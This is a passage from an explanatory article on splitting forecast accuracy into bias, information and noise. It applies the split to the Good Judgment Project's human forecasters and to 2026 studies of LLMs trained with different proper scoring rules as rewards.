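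Only calibration distinguishes these two forecasters. Satopää and colleagues point out that if the noisy forecaster knew about the noise and allowed for it, the resulting forecasts would look exactly like the less informed forecaster's. Recalibrating the noisy forecasts would have the same effect. The model's estimate of noise would then fall from 0.5 to 0 and its estimate of information from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the forecaster's evidence and random errors had not changed.

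The model also handles hedging poorly. Noise can't be negative, so it can make forecasts too extreme but never too cautious. A well-informed AI system that hedged towards 50% might therefore look poorly informed.

### What helped human forecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's three ways of improving forecasts. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to take a 45-minute course in probability, and some to work in teams instead of alone. Each year it also put the most accurate 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters".

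Mellers and colleagues applied a version of Murphy's decomposition to the first two years and found that training, teamwork and selection all improved both calibration and resolution. Satopää and colleagues asked how much of each improvement came from changes in bias, information and noise. They used yes-or-no questions and the forecasts people held 30 days before the outcome. "Yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time.

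An improvement is hard to divide among bias, information and noise because the value of changing one depends on the others. Take a forecaster with no information and unlimited noise, who says 0% or 100% at random and scores 0.5. Removing the noise first improves the score to 0.25, and adding full information then improves it to 0. If the information comes first, the score stays at 0.5 until the noise is removed, so removing the noise accounts for the whole improvement. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which here attributes 0.375 of the improvement to noise and 0.125 to information. The table gives the resulting shares of the model's estimated gains.

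| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training people in teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 30% | 19% | 51% |

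Noise reduction has the largest share in every row. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to correct biases and had described superforecasters as unusually good at finding subtle clues.

Part of the surprise comes from how the model defines bias and noise. The course warned people against overconfidence, which psychologists usually call a bias. In the model, bias means only that forecasts are too high or too low on average, and overconfidence counts as noise. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters were overconfident, especially without training, so a course that reduced their overconfidence would appear in the table as noise reduction.

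The share of the gain credited to lower noise includes better calibration as well as better discrimination. In a separate comparison, untrained people working alone had an information level of 0.32 and noise of 1.02, against 0.60 and 0.28 for superforecasters. The squared correlation, which reflects discrimination alone, was therefore about 0.08 for the untrained people and 0.41 for the superforecasters. Averaged over the two orders in which information and noise can be changed, information accounts for nearly 60% of that difference. Lower noise explains more of the superforecasters' advantage in Brier score, but better information seems to matter at least as much for their discrimination. Superforecasters were also selected for their performance, so the comparison doesn't show that putting people in elite teams caused the whole difference.

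As the outcome approached, teams' advantage in information grew, while their advantage in bias shrank. About ten days before the outcome, superforecasters briefly became more biased than ordinary teams because they underestimated the probability of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them were gambling on forecasts near 0% to win the tournament.

### Training one model with five rewards

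Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition to study AI training in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper score as the reward for each copy. The number of training steps and other settings were the same for all five.

The rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the "beta" family. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Beta scores differ in which decision thresholds they emphasize. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to thresholds around 12%, and Beta(8,8) to those around 50%.

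Turtel and colleagues tested the models on 965 new questions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date. About 28.5% of the events happened. Each model made five forecasts on every question, using the same summaries of news articles, without searching. The last three columns give the estimated contribution of each source, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean the source made the score worse.

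| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | – | – | – |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
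| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

The Brier-trained and log-trained models improved by almost the same amount, and correcting bias accounts for about 60% of the estimated gain in both. The remaining gain came almost entirely from information in the Brier-trained model, but two thirds of it came from lower noise in the log-trained model. All the models received the same articles, so a gain in information here means that a model got more out of the same evidence.

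The bias was probably a tendency to forecast "yes" too often, since the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Adding a constant to the log-odds of the untrained model's forecasts might have corrected much of this bias without training. Turtel and colleagues didn't test a recalibrated version of the untrained model, so their results don't show how much of the total gain required training.

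### Why rewards with the same ideal answer can differ

An honest forecast gets the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, but the rules differ in how much they penalize each departure from it, so the choice of rule matters while a model is still learning.

In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this case. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to their distance from that average. Suppose the event happens, and one answer gave it a 2% chance and another 10%. Their log scores differ by 1.61, while the log scores of 50% and 58% forecasts differ by only 0.15, so the same 8-point difference counts 11 times as much near zero. Under the Brier score, the two gaps are 0.150 and 0.074, a ratio of 2.

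The log reward therefore penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, which may be why the log-trained model had less noise and the lowest ECE. Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes a forecast of 2% from one of 10%, so training on it does little to make low probabilities accurate, and the model trained on it had the highest ECE of the five. With unlimited data and training, a sufficiently capable model would reach the same forecasts under every reward, but these models were trained for only 200 steps.

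A small change in the training method can also shift the ideal answer itself. The standard version of this method, group relative policy optimization, divides the differences within each group by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that this can undo the incentive for honest forecasts. Suppose that an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers lie close to 80%. Under the Brier score, small differences between the answers matter four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. That balances the fact that it happens four times as often. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the balance, so the rewards push the model towards

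$$\frac{0.8/0.4}{0.8/0.4+0.2/1.6} \approx 94\%$$

where 0.4 and 1.6 are the relative sizes of the differences for the two outcomes. When Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without this step, including it made the forecasts too extreme. It harmed calibration more than resolution and had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right. Turtel and colleagues left the step out, so it can't explain the differences between their models.

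### How reliable is the split?

Turtel and colleagues trained only one model with each reward in the main comparison, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. They repeated the Brier and log conditions with three runs each. The Brier-trained models' advantage in AUC disappeared, with both conditions averaging 0.7395, and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The decomposition still showed more information in the Brier-trained models and less noise in the log-trained models, with an estimated probability above 99.9% for each difference.

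The finding that the Brier-trained models had more information and more noise could mostly mean that their forecasts were more extreme and less well calibrated. If two forecasters discriminate equally well, the statistical model's estimate of information can be higher for one of them only if its estimate of noise is higher too, and this happens when that forecaster's probabilities are more extreme. The Brier-trained models also had a higher average ECE, 0.066 against 0.043.

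Repeated forecasts provide a test that doesn't depend on the statistical model of bias, information and noise. If the Brier-trained model has both more information and more random error than the log-trained model, it should benefit more from combining several of its forecasts. In the main comparison, taking the median of each model's five forecasts raised the Brier-trained model's AUC by 0.020, to 0.771, and the log-trained model's by 0.011, to 0.752. This supports separating information from random error, but the comparison used only one training run for each reward.

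The estimates for the other rewards are weaker. Noise contributed 1.1% to the spherical model's gain when Turtel and colleagues used one forecast per question, but −1.5% when they used the median of five. The differences in information may also come more from the length of the models' reasoning than directly from the rewards. The two models with the largest information gains produced the longest answers, averaging 1,089 tokens with the Brier reward and 2,692 with Beta(8,8), compared with 454 with the log reward.

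The percentages also depend on the assumption of normal distributions. They add up to the improvement predicted by the fitted model, which for the Brier-trained model was 9.9%, compared with an observed improvement of 11.4%. That gap is larger than some of the contributions in the table. Satopää and colleagues found in simulations that their method still recovered the parameters fairly well when the distributions weren't normal or the questions were mildly related. But they didn't simulate forecasters who hedge, and they warn that strongly related questions would need a different model.

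Ye and colleagues measured the gains from better search and better forecasting separately, without assuming any distribution. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and to forecast, and saved the articles it found before and after training. Several models then forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, by 0.011 to 0.016 on Brier's original scale. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. So about four fifths of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities, and one fifth from finding better evidence. The trained model was also 0.035 better when it had no articles at all. Much of its advantage therefore didn't depend on reading them well. These are total scores, so the larger share of the improvement could include lower bias, lower noise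 and better use of evidence.

### When is low noise worth more than information?

Which forecaster is better depends on whether the user can combine several forecasts. The noisy forecaster in the earlier table has a Brier score of 0.232, and the less informed one scores 0.210. Someone who gets a single forecast and takes it at face value should therefore prefer the less informed forecaster. A patient seeing a doctor is usually in this position, as is someone who asks an AI assistant a question once and acts on the answer.

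If the noisy forecaster can answer again with independent errors, the order reverses. The table shows the expected scores when the user averages the underlying signals.

| Number of forecasts averaged | Noisy but well informed | Less informed, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.210 |
| Unlimited | 0.167 | 0.210 |

Averaging two forecasts from the noisy forecaster is enough to put that forecaster ahead. The less informed forecaster gives the same answer every time, so asking again doesn't help. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues likewise found, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

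It is easy to ask an AI system the same question many times and average the answers, so information is more valuable in an AI system than in a person who can give only one considered opinion. But the table assumes that the errors are independent. If an AI system reacts to the same irrelevant article every time, the error is noise as the statistical model defines it, but averaging the system's answers won't remove it. Combining forecasters that make different errors might remove it. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained on different rewards, but they haven't tested this.

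Information also matters more when people use forecasts to rank cases, such as deciding which of a hundred possible crises an analyst should study first. Bias doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does the over-extremity that noise causes. Noise still changes the order, so a better-informed but noisier forecaster is better for ranking only if the extra information outweighs the extra noise. Consistency matters more when people compare individual forecasts. If an assistant's estimate for the same event moves from 40% to 60% between Monday and Tuesday, a user needs to know whether the evidence changed, and with a noisy forecaster it may not have.
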